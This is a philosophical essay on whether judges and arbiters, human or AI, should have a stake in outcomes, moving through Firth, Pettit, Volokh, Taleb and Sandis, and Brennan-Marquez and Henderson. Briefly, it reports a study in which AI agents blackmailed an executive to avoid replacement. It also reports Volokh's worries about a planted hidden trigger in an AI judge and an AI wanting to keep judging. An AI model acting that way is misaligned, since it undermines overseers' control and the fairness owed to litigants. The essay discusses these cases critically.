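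In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act wrong means, roughly, that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. He derived the observer's qualities from the ways people already try to reach sound moral opinions, such as discounting the views of someone who stands to gain. The observer knows all the relevant facts and is consistent. It is also disinterested, meaning it has no special concern for particular people, and dispassionate, meaning it has no emotions, such as jealousy, directed at them. On Firth's theory, an arbiter with a personal stake is further from the standpoint that defines a correct answer.

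Both philosophers required more than disinterest. Smith's spectator enters by sympathy into the feelings of the people involved, and Firth's observer can vividly imagine how an act would affect everyone. A coin is just as disinterested but can't do either. An AI system can describe how an eviction would affect a tenant, but that doesn't settle whether it imagines those effects in Firth's sense.

### Ruled by nobody's will

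In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) offer a political argument for removing the human arbiter. It starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases. The slave of a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could do so whenever he chose. Only an agent with a will can dominate someone in this sense, so a landslide that ruins a farmer does not dominate her.

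Law reduces domination by binding officials to rules. But where a rule is vague, an official has to decide what it requires, and the citizen then depends on the official's will. Pettit thinks such discretion is harmless, and that a person who loses has merely had bad luck, if people can contest decisions and punish abuses, have good grounds to trust the official, and share equal influence over the law, and if the law rests on reasons that everyone can accept.

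Sparks and Jayaram argue that automation carries the rule of law further than human officials can. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" still chooses whom to search, and the authorities will often defer to that choice. Even if the officer means well, the citizen depends on the officer's will, as a slave depends on the will of a kind master. If an automated system can apply the rule instead, the citizen no longer depends on anyone's will in that decision, and has no need to flatter an official or worry about the official's mood.

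The argument works best for rules that are already precise, such as a speed limit. "Reasonable suspicion" is just as vague when a computer applies it, and something has to settle the borderline cases. If the designers settled them, citizens depend on the designers' choices. If the borderline emerged from training without anyone choosing it, citizens are subject to a power that nobody has deliberately controlled. That may not be domination in Pettit's sense, because no one's will directs the power, but a person wrongly searched might not consider it much better.

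Some republicans also deny that domination needs a dominator. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men and women alike, but only the women are dominated, because society gives them a lower standing and protects them less. On her view, a system can dominate people too. Sparks and Jayaram appeal to social equality in reply, arguing that nobody is the social inferior of a machine, just as nobody is the inferior of the dead legislators whose statutes still apply. Their reply deals with the haughty official but not with a rule that itself treats one group as lesser, which a machine would apply more consistently than people do. They also admit some unease about a machine sentencing people to prison, which they attribute to the prisoner having no one to properly blame.

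### Does the ruling persuade?

In *Chief Justice Robots*, a 2019 draft, the law professor Volokh judges an arbiter only by its work. In his modified John Henry test, named after the railway worker in the folk song who raced a steam drill, ten ordinary judges and an AI program write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do, Volokh thinks the program is good enough to do the job. The program could draft the best opinion for each possible result and issue the one it rates most persuasive.

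He uses persuasion as the test because lawyers often have no agreed list of correct answers. Panel members who are persuaded by an opinion believe its result is right, so they can hardly call its author a bad judge. Findings of fact need a different test, in which the contestants would watch recorded testimony from cases where the truth is known.

Volokh values a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility only because they lead to good rulings, so he thinks nothing important is missing if a program rules better without them. He would say the same of having something at stake. He also thinks bias is easier to find in a program because, unlike with a human judge, a tester can present the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a black one, and clear its memory in between.

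However, the persuasion test can miss bias when several answers are defensible, as with the deduction for the leaking roof. A program that always favoured builders could still persuade the panel in every such case. Volokh's method of changing one detail at a time could expose this bias, but only if the testers thought to compare builders with homeowners. He concedes that the persuasion test is also of limited use when a ruling depends on predicting the effects of a new legal rule, because the panel predicts such effects poorly too.

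### The builders' argument

In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) argue for an AI arbitrator called Arbitrus.ai. They are not neutral, because Gandall is the chief executive and McLaren the chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, which owns Arbitrus.ai. They say it cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

On fairness, they argue that courts will refuse to enforce an arbitration clause that fails to provide a neutral arbitrator, and that a robot "physically cannot be partial". A human arbitrator knows that a company which keeps losing will take its business elsewhere. They cite a case in which a federal appeals court threw out an award in favour of the drinks company Monster Energy because the arbitrator had not disclosed that he part-owned the arbitration firm, which did regular business with Monster. A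 program can't own a share in anything, and although they admit that someone could rig it, they argue that the code would preserve the evidence.

Gandall and colleagues tested the system on 100 invented disputes and found no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. None of those counts measures neutrality. In one of the opinions they print, the system ruled for an insurer that had refused a woman's claim because her application lacked proof of income, but its analysis ended by suggesting that the refusal "may not be entirely justified". According to a footnote, machine-learning models separate from the language model determine who wins. The written reasons may therefore not be the reasons for the decision, and a litigant who studied them for signs of bias could miss any bias in the models that decided the case.

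The claim that code leaves a trail for investigators is also too strong. The example given is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where a line of code multiplied trading volume by a random number to produce a false figure for its insurance fund. An investigator could read that line, but a preference that a model has picked up in training is spread across a great many numerical settings and is not written in any line of code.

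### The people behind the system

The main objection to all these arguments is that even if an AI arbiter has no stake, its makers, owners and purchasers do. In the Monster Energy case, the arbitrator owned part of a firm that profited from repeat customers, whereas Fortuna owns its arbiter outright. A company that sent Fortuna 300 disputes a year at $10,000 each would be worth $3 million a year, while a consumer with a single dispute would be worth one fee at most. These incentives can matter even if the program has no information about them, because the people who train and update it know about them.

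Gandall and colleagues do not deny the risk. They think the parties should be told if one of them has private contact with the developers. They also write that arbitration is "largely designed so that you lose", and they expect the companies with the most to gain from their product not to change their contracts when consumers complain.

The American cases suggest how to treat such interests. In Monroeville the mayor took no money for himself, but the Court considered the village's financial interest. By the same reasoning, a litigant could point to the interests of the company that sells a program's rulings. *Caperton* suggests a similar doubt about a purchaser that picks the arbiter for disputes in which it will be a party. Neither decision was about software or private arbitration, so they apply only by analogy.

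Volokh also worries about the program's makers. An AI company might be large enough to often be a party in court cases, and insiders could plant a hidden trigger that changes the program's vote only in certain cases. The program could still pass every test, because none of the test cases would contain the trigger. He suggests encouraging several independently designed programs that could check one another, so that anyone who wanted to fix a result would have to corrupt more than one.

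Sparks and Jayaram agree that automation can pass on its creators' will. Their example is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. The public has no equal say in choosing the bankers, customers cannot contest the decision, and the bank may use criteria that not everyone could accept, so the algorithm encodes the bankers' interests. To avoid this, the people's representatives, or someone they appoint, must introduce the system; citizens must be able to contest its decisions; and it must weigh only factors that everyone can accept. An arbitrator that a telephone company chose for its own customers would fail the first condition and quite possibly the others.

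They add that a will expressed in general rules is better than one exercised case by case, because people can at least learn the rules and plan around them. That depends on the rules staying the same. An owner who can retrain an arbiter every month, knowing which disputes are pending, has something much closer to case-by-case control.

A public operator can meet their conditions and still have an interest in the result, because the state is a party to every criminal trial and to many disputes about tax, benefits and housing. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, expects that replacing human judges would weaken the courts' independence. He argues that courts without humans would have less democratic legitimacy, so legislatures would feel entitled to leave them less discretion. Voters who disliked a ruling would blame the legislature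 for writing a poor law or adopting a biased system, and even a government that valued independent courts might give in and tighten its control.

Winter calls this outcome uncertain, and his first step is open to doubt, since many countries have unelected judges whose independence rests on secure tenure rather than a popular mandate. But the risk exists even if that step is wrong. A minister usually cannot remove a human judge whose rulings he dislikes, and the judge can refuse to change them. With an AI system, the government may control the contract, the updates and the off switch. Volokh would replace AI judges about every three years and is willing to let elected politicians help choose them, though he suggests that evaluators with staggered 18-year terms could make the process more stable. Without some protection of that kind, a city could run an AI court that charged no fees and had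 no judge with a personal stake in the verdict, as Mayor Pugh had, but still convicted more people when the budget was short.

### Do current systems still lack a will?

Sparks and Jayaram wrote that automated systems have "neither wills nor intentions", but they were thinking of systems such as traffic cameras and programs that score loan applications. They conceded in a footnote that people could properly blame a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, but called this remote from their present concerns. That concession would undermine their main argument, because an AI with a will could dominate people.

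The possibility is less remote in 2026. AI agents now pursue goals over long series of steps and choose means that nobody specified. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, placed models from several developers in a fictional company as agents with access to email. Many of the models tried to blackmail an executive when they learned that he planned to replace them. The scenario was designed to leave few other options, so the result is little evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. It also doesn't show that the models wanted anything in the way a person does. But Pettit's account of domination requires only an agent that can interfere intentionally and without control, and it is no longer obvious that every AI system falls outside that description.

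How well the premise holds depends on the arbiter's design. A program that calculates a parking fine still fits it. A language model more or less fits it too, if it receives one case at a time, remembers none of the others and can only write a ruling. An agent that gathers its own evidence, contacts witnesses and manages a docket for months fits it much less well.

An AI system with aims of its own might have something at stake. Volokh suggested in a footnote that an AI judge might come to want to keep judging, and proposed a ban on reappointment. The ban would remove one reason to please the people who make appointments, but it would not help if a litigant asked the court to stop using the system, since the system would then be judging its own case.

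## The case that a decision-maker must have something to lose

In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013), Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and the philosopher Constantine Sandis propose that anyone whose actions might harm others should have to share in the damage, "regardless of context". They call this rule necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. Their view is almost the opposite of the view that an arbiter should have nothing at stake. People who stand to lose in this way have "skin in the game", also the title of Taleb's 2018 book.

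Taleb and Sandis take their main example from Babylon, about 3,800 years ago. The *Code of Hammurabi*, as translated in Ancient History Sourcebook, prescribed death for a builder whose badly made house fell and killed its owner. If the collapse ruined goods, he had to replace them and rebuild the house at his own expense. Taleb and Sandis call the death penalty "the best risk-management rule ever". A builder knows more about the house than the client or an inspector does, and can save money where nobody will look, such as in the foundations.

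### Deterrence, selection and fairness

The argument combines three claims. The deterrence claim is that a builder who will suffer from a collapse has a reason to pay for proper foundations. The selection claim is that bad builders eventually stop building. Taleb and Sandis compare them to bad drivers, whose own crashes take them off the road. This happens even to drivers who never think about danger and so are not deterred by it. In a talk at Google, Taleb (2019) said that systems learn by this kind of elimination even when the people in them learn nothing. The fairness claim is that it is wrong to keep the benefits of a risk and leave the harm to others, even if sharing the harm would make no one more careful.

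Hammurabi's penalties show that one of these claims can hold where another fails. Making a builder pay for a new house deters him and puts the loss on him, but he can go on building. If the collapse killed the owner's son, the code required the death of the builder's son. That may have frightened builders, and it was crudely symmetrical, but it killed someone who had done nothing and left the bad builder in business.

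The code may also have penalised careless judges. In the translation reprinted in Oregon State's *The Code of Hammurabi*, a judge whose written decision proved wrong through his own fault paid twelve times the fine he had set and permanently lost his seat. But in Johns (1904), *The Code of Hammurabi (Johns translation)*, the judge is punished for altering a judgment he had already given, which is closer to tampering than to error. Johns also warns that the code's "shall" is often permissive, so the code is weak evidence of the penalties Babylonian judges actually received.

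How much an arbiter should have to lose depends on whether the aim is deterrence or fairness. A review of Taleb's book in Skeptic magazine asks whether surgeons should be ready to suffer the same physical consequences as their patients. Taleb and Sandis had already rejected such a literal reading. They cite a Talmudic discussion of "an eye for an eye", which asks how to punish an offender who is already blind, and conclude that money can replace injury if the sum is large enough to deter. But a payment that deters is not necessarily fair. A surgeon who loses $50,000 when a patient dies may be more careful next time, but has hardly suffered an equal loss.

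### The price of carelessness

The size of a sufficient deterrent can be calculated. Suppose the arbitrator in the dispute over the leaking roof earns a flat fee. Visiting the house would take an afternoon worth $200 to him and would lower his chance of ruling wrongly from 12 per cent to 7. If he rules wrongly, there is a one-in-five chance that someone finds out, and he then loses an amount L.

If he stays at home, he can expect to lose 0.12 × 0.2 × L. If he goes, he can expect to lose 0.07 × 0.2 × L, plus the $200. The visit pays when the saving in expected penalties is at least as large as its cost:

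p × d × L ≥ c

Here c is the cost of extra care, d is the reduction in the chance of error, p is the probability that someone detects an error, and L is the penalty. With these figures, 0.2 × 0.05 × L must be at least $200, so L must be at least $20,000, twice the builder's whole claim.

For the parties, the visit is worth $200 at a much lower level of harm. It prevents one wrong ruling in 20, so it is worthwhile whenever a wrong ruling does at least $4,000 of harm. But if the arbitrator only had to repay that $4,000 when someone caught his error, the visit would save him just $40 in expected penalties, and he would not make it. The penalty has to be several times the harm to make up for the errors that go unnoticed. A penalty of 12 times the harm would be enough if at least one error in 12 were discovered.

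Taleb and Sandis worry more about people who can choose what kind of failure to risk. In their model, a manager takes a share of each period's profit, never pays back a loss, and keeps the job until the first bad period. If each period goes well with probability F, the manager can expect F/(1 − F) paid periods, however large the final loss is.

Suppose one strategy earns $1 million in 90 per cent of years and loses $1 million in the rest. Another earns $1 million in 99 per cent of years and loses $200 million in the other 1 per cent. The first makes $800,000 a year on average, and the second loses about $1 million. But a manager who takes a tenth of the profits can expect to be paid for nine years before the first loss under the first strategy, earning $900,000, and for 99 years under the second, earning $9.9 million. An arbiter whose superiors look only at how often cases go smoothly has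 a similar reason to prefer rare disasters to frequent small mistakes.

### A stake on one side

Taleb and Sandis can tell hedge fund managers to invest as much as possible in their own funds because a fund's investors all want it to grow. A builder, similarly, works for one client. But an arbiter who shared one party's losses would benefit if the other party lost.

The arbitrator described earlier faces a $20,000 penalty and a one-in-five chance of detection, so knowingly ruling wrongly would cost him $4,000 on average. With nothing else at stake, he does best to rule for whichever side is more likely to be right. But if a win for the builder would bring him $2,000 worth of future work, he will favour the builder whenever he thinks the chance that the builder is right is above 25 per cent. At exactly 25 per cent, either ruling would cost him $1,000 on average, because ruling for the builder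 carries an expected penalty of $3,000, less the $2,000 gain, and ruling for the homeowner carries an expected penalty of $1,000. If the future work were worth more than $4,000, he would rule for the builder even when certain that the builder was wrong.

A penalty for bad rulings can produce the same tilt without any bribe or promise of work. Suppose an arbitrator loses $20,000 for each error that is uncovered. The builder has a lawyer and uncovers 40 per cent of the errors made against him, while the homeowner has no lawyer and uncovers 10 per cent. A wrong ruling against the builder then costs the arbitrator $8,000 on average, and one against the homeowner costs him $2,000. He will rule for the builder whenever he thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the builder is right. An elected judge may similarly lean toward harsh sentences if voters notice lenient ones more. The inequality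 therefore supports a stake in ruling well only if reviewers are about equally likely to catch errors against either side.

### When software decides

The deterrence claim assumes that the arbiter would rather avoid effort, but an AI system gains no free time by doing less work. Threatening it also doesn't seem to help much. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that threatening AI models or offering them tips had no meaningful effect on their performance across difficult academic tests, although changes of wording sometimes changed the answer to a single question. The models they tested are now old, and a threat typed into a prompt is not a real penalty. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model holds back effort until it has something to lose.

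People can still choose to cut corners. A company can skip testing the system on old disputes, buy less computing time per case, or do without human checks. The company keeps the savings, which are the c in the inequality, so the penalty has to reach whoever trains or deploys the system.

Having something to lose can affect how people make decisions, at least sometimes. Participants in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) weighed lawsuits, professional licences and their reputations when deciding whether to adopt AI tools. One described judges who hesitated because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" if they later ran for office. This is evidence that consequences influence adoption, but not that they make users more careful. A court afraid of blame might avoid an AI system that makes fewer mistakes than its staff do.

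Responsibility may also get lost among the people involved. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that developers may expect nobody to go to prison for a system's decisions, and that authorities may struggle to fine organisations. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that people who treat an AI system as an agent may blame it instead of the people responsible. If everyone can blame someone else, L is close to zero for all of them.

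Selection carries over more easily, because it requires removing a bad arbiter, not hurting it. An operator can replace a model that rules badly with a better one, and may be able to tell the two apart sooner than it could two judges. If one error in five comes to light, an arbiter who is wrong in 7 per cent of cases will have about 1.4 known errors per 100 rulings, and one who is wrong in 12 per cent will have about 2.4. Over 100 rulings, chance can easily hide that difference. Over 10,000 rulings, the figures are about 140 and 240, a gap that chance would hardly ever produce between equally good arbiters.

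Replacing models improves rulings only if the people choosing them want accurate rulings. A telephone company may keep the model that rejects the most complaints. Taleb and Sandis describe investment firms that hide hundreds of losing funds and point to the survivors. A supplier could likewise hide its failures by quietly retiring its worst models. Removing a model also leaves its maker in business, like the Babylonian builder who paid for a new house and went on to the next job.

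The fairness claim remains even if the system is careful and its operator replaces it promptly. The system doesn't keep the profits from the risks it imposes, but its owner may be behaving like a banker who collects bonuses and leaves taxpayers with the losses. A company that charges for each ruling and pays nothing for wrong ones has the arrangement that Taleb and Sandis condemn. In *Skin in the Game*, Taleb credits the right to sue with putting some of a seller's skin "back into the game", though he thinks people will abuse it. Making the owner pay for wrong rulings would answer the complaint about profits, but it wouldn't satisfy a litigant who thinks the decision-maker itself should risk something.

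### Errors that stay hidden

Taleb and Sandis think nothing can replace skin in the game when one person takes risks that others cannot see. Yet in the inequality, a penalty is less effective when detection is less likely. If reviewers found only one wrong ruling in 50, the arbitrator would need to face a loss of $200,000 for the visit to the roof to be worthwhile.

The two positions fit together if the risk is hidden beforehand but the harm is visible afterwards, as when a house with weak foundations collapses. A wrong ruling, however, may never be noticed, since a wrongful eviction leaves the same empty flat as a rightful one. Taleb himself doubts that there can be real expertise without feedback from reality, and contrasts plumbers, who answer to their customers, with restaurants that win prizes from journalists and other restaurateurs. Judges get only imperfect checks from customers and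 peers. Nearly every case has a loser, who may complain however good the ruling was, and appeals go to other judges.

False alarms raise the necessary penalty further. If reviewers penalise a correct ruling with probability f, the incentive to take care shrinks to d × (p − f) × L, because a careful arbitrator still gets some penalties he doesn't deserve. With f at 0.05, the necessary penalty rises from $20,000 to about $26,700. If reviewers can't tell right rulings from wrong ones, as when there is no agreed answer to check against, p equals f. The arbitrator is then equally likely to be penalised whether he rules correctly or not, so no penalty is large enough to give him a reason to take care.

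Concern for getting the answer right doesn't have this weakness. An arbitrator who would give up $4,000 to avoid wronging someone will visit the roof even if he faces no penalty and no one would ever find out, because lowering the chance of wronging someone by 5 percentage points is worth $200 to him. In an extract that Penguin published, Taleb attributes doctors' restraint to their ethics and knowledge as well as to their modest stake. It is therefore hard to see why care should require a personal loss, as he and Sandis maintain, unless that loss includes the pain of having done wrong.

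### One mistake in thousands of cases

The case for a stake is stronger when an arbiter decides many disputes. Taleb and Sandis argue that someone who knows that one in 1,000 actions of a certain type ends in tragedy cannot excuse thousands of them by pointing to the small risk in each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one tragedy in 5,000 such actions is over 99 per cent.

When a single AI system decides many disputes, the risks of error are not independent across cases. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that algorithmic tools may apply the information they receive more consistently than judges do. Consistency is usually a merit, but it also means repeating the same mistakes. *Judge AI* (2026) points out that human judges differ in philosophy and in how they reach decisions, and that GPT may be unable to reproduce this variety.

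If 100 disputes depend on the same unusual clause and each goes to a different judge with a 10 per cent chance of misreading it, about ten rulings will be wrong. If one system decides them all and has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the clause in all of them, the average is still ten wrong rulings, but the likely result is either none or all 100. Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated a single mistake in this way.

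Repetition does make a flaw easier to find. If each wrong ruling has only a 2 per cent chance of coming to light, there is still about an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 will. But somebody then has to ask whether the same thing happened to the other 99 people, most of whom will not know they have a reason to ask.

Prevention also becomes cheaper for each dispute. If a supplier spends $200,000 on tests that lower the error rate by five percentage points across 10,000 cases, the cost is $20 a case. If one error in five is detected, a penalty of $2,000 for each detected error, a tenth of what the arbitrator had to face, is enough to make the tests worthwhile. But a supplier can't lose more than it has. If a flaw led to 5,000 wrong rulings that each did $4,000 of harm, the total would be $20 million, and a company with $1 million in assets would go bankrupt long before it had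 paid. Like the manager in Taleb and Sandis's model, its owners could collect fees for years from a system with a rare but enormous flaw and leave most of the loss to the people the system had ruled against.

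## The case that a judge must be open to judgment and feel its weight

Taleb and Sandis want decision-makers to suffer when they harm others, so they would have little objection to an arbiter that never ruled wrongly. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson object even to that arbiter. They accept the practical arguments for human judgment and think these may hold for another generation of AI. But they argue that even if machines become more accurate and consistent than people, a democracy would have a reason to leave judgment to those who may one day face it themselves.

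### Changing places with the defendant

They call this reciprocal exposure role-reversibility. Frank Pasquale, a law professor who reviewed their article for Jotwell, quotes what each side in a courtroom should be able to say. The judge should be able to say that the decision applies constraints "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that another person happens to be answering to them this time. The defendant should be able to say that citizens run this process themselves, and that another person happens to be running it today.

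Suppose a jury convicts a woman of drink-driving. The jurors drive home under the same alcohol limit, and any of them could later face a breath test and a jury. A machine that never drives could apply the limit without error, but it would be enforcing a rule that could never apply to it. For this reason, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat the matter as one of self-rule. They argue that people rule themselves only if those who pass judgment are also open to it, however accurate the judgments are. They think this exposure also makes people take judging more seriously, but they hold that it has intrinsic value even if it makes no decision more accurate.

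They value the jury because jurors respond to the task "as humans, not as officials". They do not claim that societies invented the jury for this reason, or that jurors need a better sense of right and wrong than judges have. Even when a jury reaches the verdict a judge would have reached, its members have recognised the burden judgment places on the person judged. Chakravarti (2026), in *AI is showing up in court cases*, similarly argues that only a human jury can grapple with the moral weight of assessing guilt.

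Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, though, argue that a judge must be open to judgment, not necessarily human. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants. By the same reasoning, a human whom no court could try, such as an absolute monarch, would fail their test. Naming an AI system as a defendant would presumably not be enough to qualify it as a judge, since it must also be vulnerable to the effects of judgment, and Pasquale doubts that a robot can truly be punished.

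They admit that accuracy may sometimes outweigh role-reversibility. Suppose juries wrongly convict three innocent people in every 100 trials, and an AI system would convict only one. Over 10,000 trials, keeping the juries would mean convicting 200 more innocent people, and knowing that their jurors could have been on trial instead would be little comfort to them. If the difference were one person in 10,000 trials, keeping the juries would be much easier to defend. The ideal doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for role-reversibility, so someone who expects AI judges to be far more accurate can accept the ideal and still prefer them.

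### Mercy and who receives it

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, also linked role-reversibility to an older tradition of thought about criminal justice, from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that no one can automate mercy even in principle. A judge who thinks "that could have been me" may be more willing to punish someone less than he deserves.

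UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a lecture that Brennan-Marquez gave in February 2026, explains why mercy might be hard to automate. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, and legal rules cannot fully explain it. For example, a car thief might deserve two years in prison but get one because his daughter is dying. If a statute halved the sentence of every thief with a dying child, he would be entitled to the shorter sentence, and a judge who imposed it would only be doing justice. A programmer who tried to write rules for mercy would therefore end up with more rules of justice.

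That is a good argument against a program made of explicit rules. A language model, however, could read about the daughter and recommend one year without anyone having written a rule about dying children. This would be mercy if mercy is a kind of result, but it may not be if mercy requires a motive such as compassion, even though the thief would still be released a year early. The lecture summary is also more cautious than the 2023 article, since it calls mercy "far harder to automate" rather than impossible.

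Mercy doesn't seem to require role-reversibility, either. For centuries monarchs held the power to pardon, although no court in their kingdoms could try them. In 1993 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Caribbean countries, commuted the death sentences of two Jamaican prisoners who had spent about 14 years awaiting execution. The judges were enforcing a constitutional ban on inhuman punishment rather than showing mercy. But they plainly grasped the seriousness of a punishment they would never face, since their own country no longer hanged murderers. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez claim only that exposure makes mercy more likely, and neither example refutes that.

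Some legal theorists do not want more mercy in the courts. *Mercy in Context* (2024) cites Jeffrie Murphy, who condemned it as a product of "morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel, who thought it breaks a norm of fair dealing with victims as well as offenders. Mercy also has well-known defenders, including Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff. The worry about fairness is stronger if judges become merciful by imagining themselves in the defendant's place. That is easier when the defendant is like them, so the people who most resemble judges may receive the most mercy. For example, a judge whose son is at university may find it easier to picture him as a student caught with cocaine than as an unemployed man caught with the same amount.

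The argument also has little bearing on civil disputes. The state can choose to punish a thief less than he deserves. But if a judge felt sorry for the homeowner with the leaking roof and let her off $2,000 she owed, the builder would lose money that the judge had no right to give away.

### Reaching the same ends by another route

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. It may be necessary for reaching those ends when humans judge, but AI judges may reach them in another way, in which case a democracy with AI judges would not need it. Similarly, when people share a cake, a familiar rule makes the person who cuts it take the last slice, which gives them a reason to cut evenly. The rule would be unnecessary if a machine cut every slice to the same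 weight.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what ends exposure serves. One may be careful judgment, since Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect exposed decision-makers to take the process seriously. An AI system does not get bored, and testers can check whether it overlooks evidence, so it seems able to judge carefully without exposure.

A judge's exposure to the law might also protect against rules that people would never tolerate for themselves, though the exposure of lawmakers probably matters more. If an AI system applied the drink-driving limit to ministers, police officers and its own developers, the people who chose the limit would still be bound by it. They might be more exposed than they are now, since a human judge may be lenient with a minister. Volokh's method of changing one detail at a time could show whether the AI system was lenient too.

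Role-reversibility might also prevent judges from becoming a class above everyone else. Sparks and Jayaram claim that nobody is the social inferior of a machine, which would resolve this worry if it were only about the machine. But a company that owned the courts' software and had arranged never to be judged by it could still stand above citizens. Making the owners answerable to the same courts would remedy this without requiring the software to be answerable too.

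Suppose an AI court achieved all these aims. The woman convicted of drink-driving could still say that her fellow citizens had made the rule and chosen the process, but she would not have a decision-maker who knew what a conviction would mean for her and could think "it might have been me". That seems a small loss when a speed camera leads to a fine, and a much larger one when someone goes to prison for 20 years. But a juror who could be prosecuted and who daydreams through the trial doesn't give her this recognition either. Her loss therefore has more to do with whether the decision-maker feels a moral burden than with whether they could stand trial themselves.

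A defender of role-reversibility could say that citizens' participation in their own government would also be missing. If a machine could predict perfectly how everyone would vote, most people would still want to hold the election. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, values participation for affirming people's status as free and equal members of a community, as well as for any improvement it brings to decisions. This is a good reason to keep juries, but a weaker reason to keep a salaried judge in a housing court, where citizens take no part in deciding. Even in American criminal courts, most convictions come from guilty pleas, without a jury.

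### How exposed are existing judges?

A judge who hears eviction cases is subject to the same housing law as the tenants in front of her, but if she owns her house and earns a good salary, she is very unlikely ever to be evicted for unpaid rent. She could be prosecuted for possessing drugs, but if the police seldom stop and search people in her neighbourhood, she runs much less risk than a young man who lives where police searches happen every day. Differences of class and race can make it almost impossible to imagine a judge and defendant changing places, even when they are equal before the law.

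If role-reversibility requires only that judges be legally subject to the same kind of judgment, nearly every judge qualifies, including those who never think about being on the other side. It is then unclear why such a remote possibility should reassure a tenant. If it requires a real risk of facing a similar case, many judges fail the test in the cases where the losing party suffers most.

Juries do better, but the defendant often could not serve on one, even though any juror could one day be a defendant. A federal jury in the United States can try a foreigner, but only citizens can be jurors, and federal law also excludes most people with felony convictions. Defendants in either group cannot describe the process as one "we exercise ourselves".

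Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that an ideal is still worth having when courts fall short of it. On this view, the shortfall is a reason to draw juries from the whole population and appoint judges from more varied backgrounds, and neither reform would bring an AI system closer to the ideal. That is a fair answer, but it makes role-reversibility a matter of degree. Replacing the drivers on a drink-driving jury with an AI system would then lose much more of it than replacing a wealthy homeowner who judges eviction cases.

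### Bearing the weight of a correct decision

Pasquale wants litigants to be able to plead their case to someone who understands "on a visceral level" the boredom and violence of prison, or the need that follows the loss of benefits. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) gives a fuller defence of the demand that an arbiter be able to feel such things, and this defence does not depend on judge and defendant being able to change places.

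She borrows from the philosopher Stephen Darwall the idea of recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. In her view, a person who faces a life sentence, or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will mean for that person's life. The decision-maker must endorse the judgment as his or her own and carry it out knowing what it does, which she calls bearing the moral weight. She argues that handing the decision to an AI system denies the person affected this respect, even if every human expert would have reached the same result.

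Her complaint therefore differs from the common one that nobody will answer for an AI system's mistakes. A company that promised to compensate every victim of error would satisfy that complaint, but not hers. She also doesn't think that sending everyone to the same unbiased AI court would help. The court would treat people alike, but none of them would stand before a judge who recognised them as a moral equal in a vulnerable position.

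Susienka thinks that AI systems cannot bear this weight because they lack self-consciousness, emotion and a human body, and do not share the vulnerability from which compassion can grow. AI systems plainly have no human body, but whether any of them has experiences is still unsettled. She also argues that even an AI system that could bear the weight would not have the obligations that people have to one another. But a judge has duties to the defendants in her courtroom because of her role, and it isn't obvious why such an AI system could not take on that role too, so this second argument needs more support than she gives it.

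She also objects that automated systems judge people as members of a statistical group, for instance by their zip code. "I deserve a judgment about my case," she writes, "not a report about people like me". The objection applies to COMPAS, a program that scores how likely offenders are to reoffend. It applies less well to a language model, which can read a person's whole file and discuss the facts of their life. The model learned to do so from other people's texts, but human judges also rely on their experience of similar people.

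Her argument also applies to people who delegate the decision. Judges who must apply a law to the person in front of them keep asking whether the law is a good one. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who thinks that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has evicted 500 families may tell a newspaper or a legislature that the law is too harsh. If an AI system evicted them, officials could still count the evictions, but perhaps nobody would have seen enough of them to be troubled. Moral burden has this benefit even if it doesn't change the judge's rulings.

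Tamez and Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, think people who discuss dignity usually worry about the wrong kind. They hold that every human being has an intrinsic dignity that no technology can reduce, but that AI can reduce the social dignity of judges, meaning the standing they have because they know the law and give reasons for their decisions. Their view is closer to Susienka's than it looks, because they accept that people can fail to honour someone's intrinsic dignity, and she objects to that failure. A defendant also has more reason to care about that failure than about the prestige of judges.

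But a judge can fail to respect someone and still have authority over her. If a judge yawns through a hearing and then rules correctly that a tenant owes three months' rent, she has treated the tenant badly, yet few people would say that the tenant may keep the money. If a machine had decided the case instead, Susienka's argument would give the tenant a complaint against whoever assigned it the case, but it would take a further argument to show that the ruling does not bind her. Role-reversibility bears on authority more directly, because its defenders present it as part of what makes judgment democratic.

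### Three minutes for each family

The yawning judge raises a difficulty for Susienka too. A judge with 60 eviction cases in a three-hour morning has three minutes for each. She may not learn that a tenant has children, let alone feel the weight of making them homeless. If respect requires a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for the particular person, such a court often fails to show it, and in those cases the tenant would lose no respect if an AI system that read every page decided instead.

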